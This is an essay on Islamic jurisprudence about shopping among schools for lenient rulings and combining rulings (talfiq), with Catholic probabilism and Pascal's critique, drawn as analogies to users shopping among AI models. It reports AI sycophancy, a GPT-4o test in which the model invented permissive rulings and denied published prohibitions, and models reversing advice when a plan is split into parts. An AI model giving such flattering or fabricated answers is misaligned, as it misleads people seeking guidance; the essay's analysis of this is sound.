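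Al-Shatibi also worried about the advisers. He quotes an eleventh-century jurist, al-Baji, who knew of muftis who thought they owed it to a friend to give whichever of their school's opinions suited him. A man told al-Baji that several muftis had ruled against him while he was away. When he came back, they said they had not known the case was his and gave him the other opinion. AI researchers would call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

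In another of al-Shatibi's stories, the tenth-century caliph al-Nasir wanted a piece of land in Cordoba that belonged to an endowment for the sick. The Maliki jurists said he could not have it. One of them, Ibn Lubaba, then proposed following the jurists of Iraq, who did not consider endowments binding. He asked his colleagues whether they had ever followed another school when they were in trouble themselves. They admitted they had, and he replied that the caliph had an even better claim to do so. Al-Shatibi saw that jurists who have allowed themselves a freedom find it hard to refuse it to a powerful person.

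### The case for it

Defenders of leniency first cite the Quran, which says that God wants ease for people and not hardship (2:185), wants to lighten their burden (4:28) and has placed no hardship on them in religion (22:78). They also cite a report by the Prophet's wife 'A'isha that whenever he had a choice between two things, he took the easier one unless it was a sin.

These texts show that difficulty has no value of its own in Islamic law, but they do not settle the dispute. 'A'isha's report applies only if the easier act is not a sin, and the strict school says that it is. Al-Shatibi accepted that the law is easygoing, but he held that its ease comes from its own principles, which include exceptions for hardship but not choosing opinions by preference.

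The layperson's freedom to ask any qualified jurist is a better argument. Early Muslims took their questions to whichever of the Prophet's companions they could reach, and no companion told them to stay with one adviser. Ahmed (2016), in *Dilemma of applying Islamic sharia'a through takhayur and talfiq principles*, quotes the maxim that later jurists drew on, "an ordinary layperson is not a school follower". Belonging to a school requires some understanding of its methods, which most people lack. Ahmed writes that most schools let laypeople choose among them, as long as they then followed the chosen school on that matter. A person who married under Hanafi rules, for example, had to follow them on divorce too. Jurists were much more divided about *talfiq*, which combines rulings from different schools in a single act or transaction.

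Later writers who defend pursuing concessions most often cite Ibn al-Humam (d. 1457), a Hanafi jurist who taught in Cairo. He wrote that he knew of nothing in revealed texts or in reason that stops a layperson from taking the most lenient opinion on each question, and that he had never found anyone being blamed for it under the law. He suspected that other jurists had made rules against switching schools mainly to discourage people from pursuing concessions. He still required that the opinion come from someone qualified to form one, and that the person not have already acted on a different opinion in the same matter.

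Al-Qarafi (d. 1285), a Maliki jurist, examined an earlier jurist's rule that people may switch schools as long as they do not pursue concessions. He agreed with it if "concessions" means opinions that contradict clear texts or a consensus. But if it means anything that makes life easier, ordinary Malikis break the rule too, because their school is unusually lenient about the purity of water and the wording of contracts. Every school is lenient on some matters, so a ban on easy rulings would condemn loyal followers as well as people who shop among schools. The fault must therefore lie in how a person selects rulings.

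The defenders can also accept most of al-Shatibi's argument and deny that its conclusion is so bad. A person who always takes the lightest of the four schools' rulings still has to pray, fast, give alms and avoid theft and adultery, because no school allows them to do otherwise. The law stops restraining them only on questions that learned and honest people could not settle. Likewise, someone who shops among AI models is still constrained wherever the models all agree. This is less reassuring if the disputed questions are important, as they were in Islamic law, where they included divorce, debt and the death penalty.

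Many jurists took positions between the two camps. Taqi al-Din al-Subki (d. 1355) allowed people to follow another school's view when they thought it more accurate, when it was more cautious, or when they had a real need, but not as a habit. In 1993 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which brings together jurists from many countries, also accepted lenient opinions only under certain conditions.

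### Whether every jurist is right

This dispute rests on another, about whether a disputed question has a single right answer. Fallibilists held that God has one ruling for every case, and that when qualified jurists disagree, at most one of them has found it. Infallibilists held that where no text is decisive, there is no ruling to find, and that every qualified jurist who reaches a conclusion by honest effort is right.

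If the fallibilists are correct, someone who picks the lightest opinion may be picking an error. It does not follow that they make more errors than other people. Suppose there are 20 disputed questions with one permissive and one strict answer each, and that each answer is right half the time. Suppose also that any given school takes the permissive side half the time, without being any better than chance at finding the right answer. A layperson can then expect these results:

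| What the person does | Times they permit themselves something forbidden | Times they deny themselves something permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the lightest ruling | 10 | 0 |
| Follows one school throughout | 5 | 5 |
| Always takes the strictest ruling | 0 | 10 |

All three are wrong ten times. The person who pursues concessions makes only one kind of mistake, treating forbidden things as permitted, and whether this is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Giving up chess needlessly does little harm. But if a woman stays in a ruined marriage because her school wrongly makes divorce too hard, the strict ruling has done her serious harm. A person who can tell which jurists are more reliable does better than all three. If they follow a jurist who is right 70 percent of the time and errs equally in both directions, the expected number of mistakes falls to six, three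 of each kind. This is why al-Ghazali's comparison with doctors matters so much to a fallibilist.

Infallibilism removes this objection, since a person who follows any qualified jurist cannot be following an error. But al-Ghazali was an infallibilist, and he still forbade laypeople to pick the most pleasant opinion. He thought God made people follow their best judgment so that they would not wander wherever desire led, like animals without a bridle. Al-Shatibi, who believed the law has only one answer to each question, gave much the same reason. Their objection to choosing by desire therefore holds whichever theory is true. It also applies to a moral relativist who shops among AI models. The relativist thinks no model's verdict can be mistaken, but a verdict chosen for convenience still gives the relativist no guidance.

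In a later theory, the right answer depends on who is asking. The sixteenth-century Egyptian mystic al-Sha'rani believed that God had deliberately put contradictory statements into the sources of the law. *Al-Sha'rani's al-Mizan* describes his theory that every situation has two correct rulings, an easy one for people who are weaker in faith and a strict one for the select few. Cambridge Muslim College, introducing a book by its former research fellow Samer Dajani, places al-Sha'rani in a line of Sufi scholars who defended a pluralist view of the law. On this theory the schools' disagreement is a mercy, but people aren't free to choose either ruling, because anyone able to follow the strict one should do so. Laypeople have to judge their own strength honestly, and those who want the easy ruling have a reason to think themselves weak.

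### Choosing a judge in Cairo

In 1265 Sultan Baybars, who ruled Egypt and Syria, appointed four chief judges in Cairo, one from each school. The Mamluk sultans who followed him kept the system until their sultanate fell in 1517. Historians disagree about his motives. Quadri lists several explanations, among them the arrival of refugees from the Mongol invasions and the ruling elite's wish to contain the Shafi'i establishment. Rapoport (2003), in *Legal Diversity in the Age of Taqlid*, argues that the purpose was to make the law both uniform and flexible. Each judge had to apply the established doctrine of one school, which limited judges' discretion and made their rulings predictable. Litigants had flexibility because they could choose among the four doctrines, whatever their own school.

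It is easier to shop among judges when their rulings are predictable. Mauder (2021), in *Legal Diversity at the Late Mamlūk Court*, explains that anyone who knew a judge's school of law and its literature could predict his ruling with a high degree of certainty. A man who wanted to marry his male slave to a free woman went to a Hanbali judge, because only the Hanbalis could approve the match. A creditor who wanted to imprison a debtor who claimed to be bankrupt needed a Hanafi. Anyone who wanted to ensure that a proven heretic was put to death went to a Maliki. Because the judges' appointment documents listed such specialities, Mauder concludes that "madhhab shopping" (*madhhab* is the Arabic word for a school of law) was an accepted practice.

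The creditor and the heretic's accuser wanted strict rulings against other people, whereas al-Shatibi and his opponents mostly discussed believers who wanted to make their own lives easier.

The military elite used the system especially skilfully. Most were Hanafis, but many had grown up on the Asian steppes, where people ate horses, and they followed the Shafi'i doctrine that allowed horse meat. They also went to Hanbali judges to approve the purchase and sale of endowed property, which the other schools considered illegal. Eating horse meat harmed no other person, but selling endowed property on bad terms could leave the endowment's beneficiaries worse off, as in the story of the caliph and the endowment for the sick.

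These soldiers learned the differences between the schools from experts. Sultan al-Ghawri, who reigned from 1501 to 1516, held salons at the Cairo Citadel two or three evenings a week, and about a third of the topics concerned law. At one of them he asked the Hanafi chief judge whether a prayer was valid if the worshipper's hand did not stick out of the sleeve of a Sallari tunic, the elite's preferred dress. The judge answered that Hanafi authorities considered this reprehensible and Shafi'i authorities did not. The sultan, himself a Hanafi, asked whether wearing the tunic was preferable. The judge advised his fellow Hanafi to follow the Shafi'i view, saying that wearing it was obviously preferable because it showed the perfection of the ruler's manners.

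Al-Ghawri also used the differences between the schools when he policed his subjects' prayers. According to one salon account, a person became liable to punishment after missing six prayers under Hanafi law but after only one under Shafi'i law. Hanafis pardoned offenders who repented, while Malikis executed offenders even if they repented. Mauder finds that the sultan seems to have treated most people in Cairo with the relative leniency of the Hanafis. Only those who had also made explicit statements of unbelief had to fear the Maliki standard.

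The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517 and briefly tried to impose the Hanafi school, but soon accepted that people could choose among schools. In *Pragmatism in Islamic Law*, Ibrahim (2015) studied more than a thousand cases from three Egyptian courts of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and found that the lower classes used this choice to avoid harsher doctrines. Families from different social classes used rulings from more than one school to ease their transactions, especially marriages, divorces and endowments. Sometimes they used two schools in the same case to avoid the final dissolution of a marriage. According to Justin Parrott's review for the Middle East Librarians Association, the cases in the book also concern sales, contracts and property.

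Most of this looks like relief from practical problems. A couple could stay married, for example, because a second school recognised their marriage, and the court handled the case openly, with a judge and a written record. Eminent jurists often attended such proceedings, and Ibrahim infers from their presence that legal theorists accepted the practice. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since a jurist could attend a hearing without approving of the outcome.

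Signs of decay are harder to find in such records. A register can show which doctrine a family used, but not whether its members became less honest or less devout. It also contains little about people who lost by a transaction and never came to court. The jurists' own position did change. Ibrahim describes nearly unanimous opposition among early jurists to choosing rulings for their usefulness, then growing acceptance from the thirteenth century. By the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, jurists were citing court practice as a reason to permit combining rulings. Al-Shatibi would probably have seen this as standards giving way to desire. Ibrahim sees legal theory responding to society as well as shaping it. The court records fit both views, because the two sides disagree about whether the relaxation was good, not whether it happened.

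Egypt's courts also had a safeguard, because the judge had to apply the established doctrine of whichever school the litigant chose, including the parts the litigant disliked. An AI model isn't bound by a body of doctrine in this way, and its advice can change with the order in which a user presents the facts.

### Fatwas from chatbots

Muslims can now put such questions to Islamic chatbots. Ahmad's survey covers more than a dozen, which differ in the religious law they draw on and in how authoritative their answers are meant to be. WisQu draws on Shia law, while most of the others follow Sunni thought. Ansari Chat presents several scholarly views. SheikhGPT acts as a scholar and gives rulings, whereas ChatILM avoids presenting its answers as fatwas. Dubai's religious affairs department runs a "Virtual Ifta" service that answers a fixed set of common questions. A user could choose among these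 by sect, or look for the one that gives rulings most readily.

Ahmad is more concerned about users who never learn that they have a choice. Most of the systems produce a single fluent answer, which can make a disputed question look settled. If a chatbot adapts to its user, it may favour opinions close to the user's own. The user then receives a convenient ruling without seeking it, so al-Shatibi's charge of following desire no longer clearly applies. It is also unclear who else should answer for the ruling. A mufti is accountable to God and the community for a fatwa, but Ahmad argues that responsibility for a chatbot's ruling is spread across developers, institutions and the people who select the data. The survey compares how the chatbots are built and presented, but does not test their rulings.

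Jan (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, tested a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on rulings about yoga in June 2025. Some Muslim scholars forbid yoga because of its Hindu origins, while others allow it as physical exercise without the chants and meditation. Jan collected 14 fatwas that scholars and institutions in about a dozen countries had published online, and asked the model what each scholar or institution had ruled. The model's answer matched the fatwa's conclusion in six cases. In the other eight, it presented the ruling as more permissive than it was.

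Several of the model's errors were inventions. It linked to the correct video of the preacher Assim al-Hakeem forbidding yoga, but reported that he allowed it and quoted a different scholar with a similar name. A fatwa institute in Zambia forbids yoga, but the model cited an unrelated ruling on fire cupping as a fertility treatment and concluded that yoga was allowed for medical conditions. It wrote that Jamia Binoria in Pakistan and the Jamiatul Ulama in South Africa had issued no fatwa on yoga and inferred that they would permit it, but both had published prohibitions. It also wrote that the scholar Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid had never addressed yoga by name, although his ruling against it had more than 345,000 views.

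Jan's own summaries make the other three errors debatable. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta accepted the physical movements but objected to calling them yoga. Malaysia's National Fatwa Council ruled against yoga that includes religious or spiritual elements. IslamWeb, a fatwa site in Qatar, said a modified form might be permissible but did not recommend it. According to GPT-4o, all three allowed purely physical yoga, which is at least close to the summaries. If these three answers are counted as correct, the model was right nine times and wrong five.

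After the recount, the errors still lean towards permission. All five clear errors were about the seven outright prohibitions, and the model never turned a conditional permission into a prohibition. If the five errors had been spread at random across the 14 fatwas, the chance of all of them falling on those seven would have been about 1 percent. Jan suggests that when the model could not find a ruling, it guessed in favour of permission. The two prohibitions it reported correctly may have been more prominent online.

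The test is small, and Jan asked each question once, all in a single session, so earlier answers may have affected later ones. Jan also limits the findings to GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The findings describe how it handled one subject in 2025 and do not show that current models lean the same way.

Jan argues that even a correct answer from a model would not be a fatwa, because a fatwa gets its authority from a qualified scholar who reasons from the sources and takes responsibility for the result. A Muslim who disagrees would still have had a problem with GPT-4o's answer. Ibn al-Humam allowed people to take the lightest opinion of any qualified jurist, but no jurist at the institute in Zambia had given the permission that GPT-4o attributed to it.

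## Combining rulings into a plan that no authority would approve

Combining rulings (*talfiq*, from a verb for joining pieces together) means following several jurists on different parts of the same act, which may result in an act that none of them would accept. It differs from pursuing concessions, where a person takes a complete ruling from one jurist on each question.

Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi (d. 1731), a Hanafi jurist and Sufi from Damascus, wrote a treatise on the subject. According to a summary by Aaron Spevack, he allowed laypeople to pray as Hanafis, fast as Shafi'is, give alms as Malikis and make the pilgrimage as Hanbalis, and to choose among the schools in business matters too. They did not need a pressing reason and did not have to think the school they chose had the better argument. Within a single act, however, they had to meet all the conditions of one school.

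He illustrates this with the ablution before prayer. Someone takes water from a supply of about 216 litres into which something impure has fallen, without changing its taste, smell or colour. The person washes without intending it as an ablution, in the wrong order, with pauses, without rubbing the limbs and without first saying the name of God. All four schools reject the result:

| School | Why the ablution is invalid |
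|---|---|
| Hanafi | The impurity spoiled the water, even though the water looks, smells and tastes the same |
| Shafi'i | The person did not intend to purify themselves and ignored the order (face, arms, head, feet) |
| Maliki | The person did not rub the limbs and paused between them |
| Hanbali | The person did not say the name of God first |

Yet each of these omissions is acceptable to some school. The Shafi'is accept the water. The Hanafis object only to the water, so they would accept the same careless washing if the water were clean. Al-Nabulusi concluded that a person who washes like this isn't following any jurist and is only playing with religion, because no mufti of any school would approve the ablution.

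Combining rulings can have more serious consequences in marriage. IslamQA's online fatwa *Is Marriage without a Wali Valid?* answers a woman who feared that she was already married. At 16, she had been alone on the phone with a boyfriend when another man asked her three times whether she accepted the boyfriend in marriage, and she said yes each time. Six years later, she was engaged to someone else. Hanafis let a woman marry without a guardian but require two witnesses who hear the contract. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, required a guardian and a public announcement but no witnesses. Her phone call had neither a guardian nor witnesses, so no school considered it a marriage, and the rule against combining the schools' exemptions helped her.

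The fatwa also quotes the fourteenth-century Shafi'i jurist al-Isnawi, who says that a couple who marry without a guardian, following the Hanafis, or without witnesses, following Malik, are safe from the fixed penalty for illicit sex. A couple who do without both are not, because Malik and the Hanafi founder, Abu Hanifa, both consider that marriage invalid. Protection therefore depended on one respected jurist accepting the whole marriage.

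Some versions of this example also leave out the dower, the payment a husband owes his wife. But SeekersGuidance's *Is a Nikah Valid in the Presence of Three Female Witnesses* explains that a marriage contract is valid whether or not it mentions the dower, and that the husband owes it either way.

### What remains after every concession

These examples have a common structure. Suppose that adviser *i* approves a plan only if it meets every requirement in a set *Rᵢ*. A shopper drops any requirement that at least one adviser omits, so the finished plan meets only the requirements that all *n* advisers share:

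*C* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*

Adviser *i* will approve this plan only if *Rᵢ* contains nothing beyond *C*. Any adviser with even one further requirement will reject it.

So only an adviser who is at least as lenient as all the others on every point can approve the plan. If there is such an adviser, the shopper can ask that one about the whole plan. Combining rulings helps only when every adviser is stricter than another on at least one point, as was true of the four schools.

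The following case is invented. A manager wants to dismiss an employee for poor work without giving a warning, to be vague about the reason and to pay only the legal minimum. The manager asks a different AI model about each part:

- Model A accepts a dismissal without warning, provided that the manager is honest about the reason and pays generously.
- Model B accepts a vague reason, provided that the employee has had a warning and will leave with generous pay.
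- Model C accepts the minimum payment, provided that the employee has had a warning and an honest explanation.

The manager remembers the three permissions but forgets the conditions. No requirement appears in all three sets, so *C* is empty. Each model would reject the finished plan for two reasons.

A plan can be much easier to get approved in parts than as a whole. Suppose three models each approve any given part with probability 0.5, independently, and approve a whole plan only if they approve every part. For a three-part plan, the chance that at least one model approves the whole is 33 percent, but the chance that every part is approved by at least one model is 67 percent. For a five-part plan, the chances are 9 and 51 percent. Real models tend to agree with one another, which would narrow the gap. The manager might also need only one model. In Tennant and colleagues' tests, models sometimes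 reversed their advice when considerations were split across two messages, so a model might approve piece by piece a plan that it would reject as a whole.

People can borrow a lenient ruling without this problem if they accept the rest of that adviser's requirements. The Hanafi jurist al-Shurunbulali (d. 1659) wrote a treatise answering a question about a Hanafi with a bleeding wound. Bleeding breaks an ablution for Hanafis but not for Malikis. Al-Shurunbulali allowed the man to follow Malik, even without an excuse, provided he washed as Malik required, with intention, without pauses, and while rubbing his limbs. Hanafis only recommend these things.

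### Voting on each part

Legal scholars and political theorists study a related problem called the discursive dilemma, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant did what the contract would have forbidden. A majority accepts each point, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that if a procedure treats all members alike and all propositions alike, it cannot always turn consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent set of collective ones.

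The manager would face this dilemma if each model objected to only one part of the plan:

| | Skip the warning | Give a vague reason | Pay the minimum | Carry out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Even an honest manager who asked all three models about each part and followed the majority would end up with a plan that all three reject. In the earlier version, only one model supported each part, so a majority vote would have rejected the first part. Combining rulings needs only one model to approve each part, so it succeeds much more often than following the majority.

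The manager's problem is also easier to escape than the court's. A court has to reach a joint decision and give reasons for it, and if it votes only on the outcome, the majority's views on the separate points no longer support its decision. The manager doesn't have to reconcile the models' views, and can avoid the problem by showing any one of them the whole plan.

### Whether rejection by everyone matters

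Defenders of combining can point out that al-Nabulusi himself allowed combinations that no school teaches. He accepted praying as a Hanafi and fasting as a Shafi'i, though no jurist recommends it. If each part of an ablution also has the support of a respectable jurist, it isn't obvious why combining those parts should be worse than combining schools across prayer and fasting.

Al-Nabulusi answers that laypeople who can't judge the evidence do their duty by following a qualified jurist. When they pray as Hanafis and fast as Shafi'is, they follow a jurist in each act. But no jurist has concluded that the combined ablution is valid, so they aren't following anyone when they perform it. This argument works even for those who believe that every qualified jurist is right.

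Those who think there is one right answer can also ask how likely the ablution is to be valid. If one of the four schools is right about every requirement, an ablution that all four reject is invalid. But each school could be right about some requirements and wrong about others. Al-Nabulusi's example omits six requirements. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of being mistaken. The ablution is valid only if all six are mistaken, so its chance of being valid is 1 in 64. The Hanafi version with clean water, which one whole school accepts, omits five of them, so its chance is 1 in 32, which is still low and only twice as high.

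Rejection by all four schools therefore means more if each school's rulings form a coherent set. They do to some extent, since each school has its own legal method. Hellyer, in *Clarifying the Issue of Talfiq in Islamic Law*, reports that the Shafi'i scholar al-Kurdi thought it better to follow a weaker opinion from one's own school than to borrow from another, partly because a school uses the same method to reach all its opinions.

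A further reason is that one requirement can make up for the lack of another. According to a Hanafi text quoted by IslamQA, witnesses make a marriage known and so protect the wife from an accusation of fornication. Malik did not require witnesses, but he did require a guardian and an announcement, which also makes the marriage known. Each school thus gave up one safeguard but kept others. A secret marriage with no guardian and no witnesses has none of them. Similarly, each of the manager's models was lenient about one part of the dismissal on the assumption that the employee would be treated well in the others. It is harder to see how rubbing one's arms could make up for not saying the name of God. Rejection by every adviser is therefore a more serious warning about the marriage and the dismissal than about the ablution.

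Al-Nabulusi also claimed that jurists unanimously considered such combinations invalid. Spevack doubts this, because the issue probably arose only after the time of the schools' founders, and jurists disagree about whose consensus counts. Ergin (2023), in *19. ve 20. Yüzyıl Kahire'sinde Telfike Dair Yeni Arayışlar*, names three sixteenth-century Hanafis who allowed combining, including the well-known jurist Ibn Nujaym. Alawy and Ubaidillah (2025), in *Studi Komparasi antara Legalitas Talfīq dalam Qaḍiyyah Tunggal Perspektif Ibnu al-Himām al-Hanafi*, write that even in the time of the Prophet's companions, people began an act of worship on one mufti's advice and finished it on another's. Modern defenders of combining cite Ibn al-Humam, who allowed laypeople to take the lightest opinion on each question. But Alawy and Ubaidillah think citing him is a mistake, because they read him as rejecting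 combining within a single matter.

### Where one act ends and another begins

Al-Nabulusi's rule depends on what counts as one act. Two sixteenth-century Shafi'i jurists disagreed about this, according to Ergin. Ibn Ziyad applied the ban only within a single matter, so a person could wash by one school's rules and then pray by another's. Al-Haytami extended the ban to closely connected matters. For example, he did not accept a prayer in which the worshipper had wiped only part of the head during ablution, as the Shafi'is allow, and then relied on Malik's view that dogs are pure.

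Al-Shurunbulali repeats a story about Abu al-Tayyib al-Tabari, an eleventh-century Shafi'i judge who was about to begin the Friday prayer when a bird's droppings fell on him. Shafi'is consider droppings impure, so he said, "I am a Hanbali," and began to pray. He had presumably washed as a Shafi'i. Ibn Ziyad would not have objected, but al-Haytami would have asked whether the judge's ablution was also valid for Hanbalis.

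Acts can also be connected over time, so that a past choice of rule binds a person in the same transaction but not in later ones of the same kind. Hanafi law lets a neighbour take over a property from an outside buyer, and Shafi'i law does not. According to an earlier scholar quoted by al-Shurunbulali, a Hanafi buyer who has handed a property over to a neighbour can't get it back by switching to the Shafi'i rule. If he later buys a different property, however, he may follow the Shafi'i rule and keep that property.

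In another of al-Shurunbulali's cases, a man divorces his wife under duress. The Hanafis count the divorce as valid, so he marries her sister once the waiting period is over. A Shafi'i then tells him that the divorce never took effect. He may not sleep with the first sister as a Shafi'i and the second as a Hanafi, because neither school would let him be married to both. One commentator noted that he could still return to the first and leave the second, since on the Shafi'i view he was still married to the first.

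One test of whether two parts belong to the same act is whether an adviser's verdict on one changes when the adviser learns about the other. By this test, the dismissal is a single act, however many questions the manager divides it into. The test also supports al-Haytami's view of prayer, because a prayer is valid only after a valid ablution.

But jurists can trap people by defining an act too broadly. Jamaludin, Buang and Purkon (2024), in *Talfīq as A Method for Legal Solutions in Contemporary Islamic Law*, point out that a divorce has legal effect only if the marriage was valid. A strict Shafi'i could therefore refuse to recognise a couple's divorce because they had married under Hanafi or Maliki rules. The couple could then find it hard to end a marriage that everyone around them considers real.

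### Combining for the public good

Al-Nabulusi's examples affect only the person who combines the rulings, but some combinations hurt other people. Spevack (2018), in *Hāshiyat al-Bajūrī*, examines one described by Ibrahim al-Bajuri, a Shafi'i scholar in nineteenth-century Cairo. A woman whose husband had divorced her three times could return to him only after another marriage had been consummated and ended in divorce. Some couples used a young boy as the second husband. A Shafi'i judge recognised the marriage, a Maliki or Hanbali judge let the boy's guardian end it, and a Shafi'i judge then let the woman return to her first husband.

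According to al-Bajuri, nearly all the scholars of his time considered the scheme invalid. The Shafi'i school allowed a boy to marry only if it was in his interest, and al-Bajuri thought this arrangement did him great harm. Some people argued that the boy gained from the money he might be paid. Al-Bajuri replied that the sum was usually trivial, and that the law's intended benefit was a wife who would look after a child with nobody else to care for him. His objection is stronger than al-Nabulusi's because it does not depend on whether other authorities would reject the scheme.

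Reformers have defended combining rulings because it can help people. Most scholars opposed it in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but this opposition weakened in the late nineteenth. Ergin thinks the main reason was that Muslim states were writing modern legal codes, and combining rulings gave them an alternative to importing European law. He has clear evidence of this from Istanbul, but in the treatises from Cairo, scholars debate whether combining is legitimate without saying that they have legislation in mind.

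The Ottoman scholar Elmalılı Hamdi, for example, proposed a combined rule for goods that a buyer has not yet seen. If the seller had not described the goods, the buyer would have the Hanafi right to cancel after seeing them. If the seller had described them, the buyer could cancel only if they did not match the description, as in Maliki law. He argued that this rule would suit modern commerce better and that jurists could also reach it directly from the sources of the law.

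Hamdi gave reasons for the rule as a whole, but the manager has given none for the dismissal as a whole. Once a competent jurist gives such reasons, the combination is a new opinion that other jurists can examine, much as they examined the opinions of the schools' founders. Hamdi's rule would also apply to every buyer and seller, and they would know it before any dispute arose. The manager could try to defend the whole dismissal too, perhaps by arguing that the employee had put customers in danger, but the three separate permissions would add nothing to that argument.

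Modern examples of combining are rarer than its defenders suggest. Jamaludin and colleagues explain that most codes take a complete rule from another school. In Egypt and several other countries, for instance, the law gives grandchildren a share of a grandparent's estate if their parent died first. This rule comes from the Zahiri school, which is not one of the surviving four.

Indonesia's rule on the alms due at the end of Ramadan combines rulings from two schools of Islamic law. Shafi'is require 2.5 kilograms of food. Hanafis require 3.8 kilograms but accept its value in money. The Indonesian religion ministry asks for 2.5 kilograms and accepts either food or money. Someone who pays the value of 2.5 kilograms in cash therefore satisfies neither school, since the Shafi'is require food and the Hanafis require more. Jamaludin and colleagues defend the rule because cash is more practical and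 poor people do not always need rice. That is a good reason for accepting money, but it does not explain the amount. The poor receive about a third less than under the Hanafi rule, so a full defence would have to explain why donors should be allowed to pay in cash, as Hanafis permit, while giving only the smaller Shafi'i amount.

Legislation also takes a choice away from individuals. Ahmed notes that jurists traditionally discussed selecting and combining rulings as something private people did, not governments. Egypt's family law of 2000 relied on a minority opinion in the Maliki school to let wives obtain a divorce on their own initiative. Opponents called it less Islamic than the old law, although legislators had also written the old law by selecting and combining rulings. The new law helped women whose husbands refused to divorce them, but a government with the same power could also choose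 a stricter rule for everyone.

Spevack observes that al-Nabulusi's position would rule out many financial transactions that Islamic banks justify by their benefit to society. A common example is the cost-plus sale, which replaces a loan at interest. A customer asks the bank to buy a car and promises to buy it from the bank at a higher price, usually in instalments. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, allowed such sales if the customer remained free to back out. Some Maliki jurists held that promises could be binding, but their school did not allow this kind of sale. Many banks combine al-Shafi'i's permission with a binding promise. They argue that they could not afford to buy goods for customers who might change their minds. But a binding promise removes the freedom on which al-Shafi'i's permission depended. The banks therefore need to show that the whole arrangement leaves customers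 better off, which they can't do by citing one jurist for the sale and another for the promise.

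## Catholic and Jewish rules on asking a second authority

Catholic theologians and the rabbis of the Talmud also had to decide what believers may do when authorities disagree. The Catholics mostly debated how much support an opinion needs before anyone may act on it. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and argument, has rules on whom a person may ask after one authority says no and which answers they may combine.

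### Medina's rule and its rivals

Catholics confess their sins to a priest, who must decide what counts as a sin before he can absolve them. For hard cases about loans, contracts or marriage, priests turned to theologians' handbooks, which often disagreed. Theologians called an opinion "probable", without meaning a numerical probability, if it had enough support for a reasonable person to accept it. *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) explains that an opinion and its opposite could both be probable, since competent experts could hold either. Someone who found one better supported could still call the other probable because respected people held it.

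Schuessler (2026), in *Probabilitas*, describes the choices that medieval theologians allowed. People could follow the opinion that most of the better authorities held, the one they themselves found better supported, or the safer one, meaning the one with less risk of sin. They had to follow the safer opinion only where a mistake could do very serious harm, for instance in matters of faith.

In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, wrote that a probable opinion "may be followed, even if the opposite opinion is more probable". This doctrine became known as probabilism. Suppose most theologians think a merchant who lends money may not charge for the profit he could have made with it, but a respected minority thinks he may. A merchant who found the majority more convincing could not charge under the older rules, but he could under Medina's.

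According to New Advent's biography of Medina, some scholars think he stated the principle in the abstract and did not intend to change how people were supposed to act. His successors did apply it in practice. Schuessler writes that by the middle of the seventeenth century, almost all Spanish and Portuguese theologians were probabilists, and most other Catholic theologians accepted the doctrine too.

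The rival systems differed over when a person may follow the more lenient opinion:

| System | When a person may follow the lenient opinion |
|---|---|
| Rigorism | Not even when it is the best supported of all the probable opinions |
| Probabiliorism | When it has better support than the strict opinion |
| Equiprobabilism | When it has about as much support as the strict opinion, if the doubt is whether a law exists |
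| Probabilism | When it has solid support, even if the strict opinion has more |
| Laxism | When it has any support, however slight |

### How one author could be enough

Medina defined a probable opinion as one "upheld by wise men and supported by the best arguments". Later theologians said an opinion had intrinsic probability if there were good reasons for it, and extrinsic probability if competent people accepted it. Some then argued that acceptance by one such person could be enough for extrinsic probability.

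Their argument is best known from an opponent, the mathematician Blaise Pascal, in *The Provincial Letters*, which he began publishing in 1656. He quotes several of its defenders, mostly Jesuits, and their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An opinion is probable if there is a weighty reason to accept it.
2. A learned and pious author would not hold an opinion without a good reason.
3. So the author's approval shows that a good reason exists, even if the reader does not know what it is.
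4. One such author can therefore make an opinion probable.
5. By Medina's rule, anyone may follow a probable opinion, even against a better supported one.
6. So anyone may do whatever one such author permits.

The Jesuit Tomás Sánchez defended the fourth step by comparing the author to a witness. He argued that if a trustworthy man's word can convince us that something happened in Rome, it should carry the same weight in morals. The comparison is weak because a witness saw something his listeners did not, whereas a theologian usually has the same texts and arguments as the colleagues who disagree with him. Also, few people would go on believing a witness if several equally honest witnesses contradicted him.

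Later probabilists were stricter. According to the early twentieth-century Catholic Encyclopedia article *Probabilism*, most wanted five or six theologians, notable for prudence and learning, to have reached the opinion independently. Theologians who merely collected other people's opinions did not count.

Requiring five authors instead of one makes permission much harder to find. Suppose 20 authors each independently permit an act with probability 0.1. At least one permits it 88 percent of the time, but five or more do so only 4 percent of the time. Requiring independence would also matter for AI models. In Kohli's experiment, nine models were worth only about two independent votes, so even a unanimous verdict might not amount to five independent opinions.

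### Pascal's attack

Pascal sided with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, and wrote his letters as satire. The narrator interviews a cheerful Jesuit who explains the system with quotations from real books. When the narrator asks how anyone can choose between two theologians who contradict each other, the Jesuit answers that a person "has only to follow the opinion which suits him best", even if the other opinion is safer or better supported. He cites two authors who allow people to seek out an occasion of sin for a good purpose, and although he admits that he disagrees with them, he assures the narrator that it is quite safe to follow them.

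Pascal also describes how a new permission becomes established. A theologian publishes it, and if the Church does not object, its silence counts as approval. After some years the opinion is fully probable. One admirer praised the theologian Antonino Diana for making many opinions probable in this way, so that people who follow them "do not sin now, though they would have sinned formerly". The narrator concludes that the same act is a sin only for someone who does not know the theologians' doctrine.

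A probabilist could accept part of this, since blame often depends on what a person had reason to believe. A doctor who gives a harmful drug on good advice is less to blame than one who gives it on a guess. But this defence does little for someone who decided to act and then looked for a book that allowed it, instead of first asking what was right.

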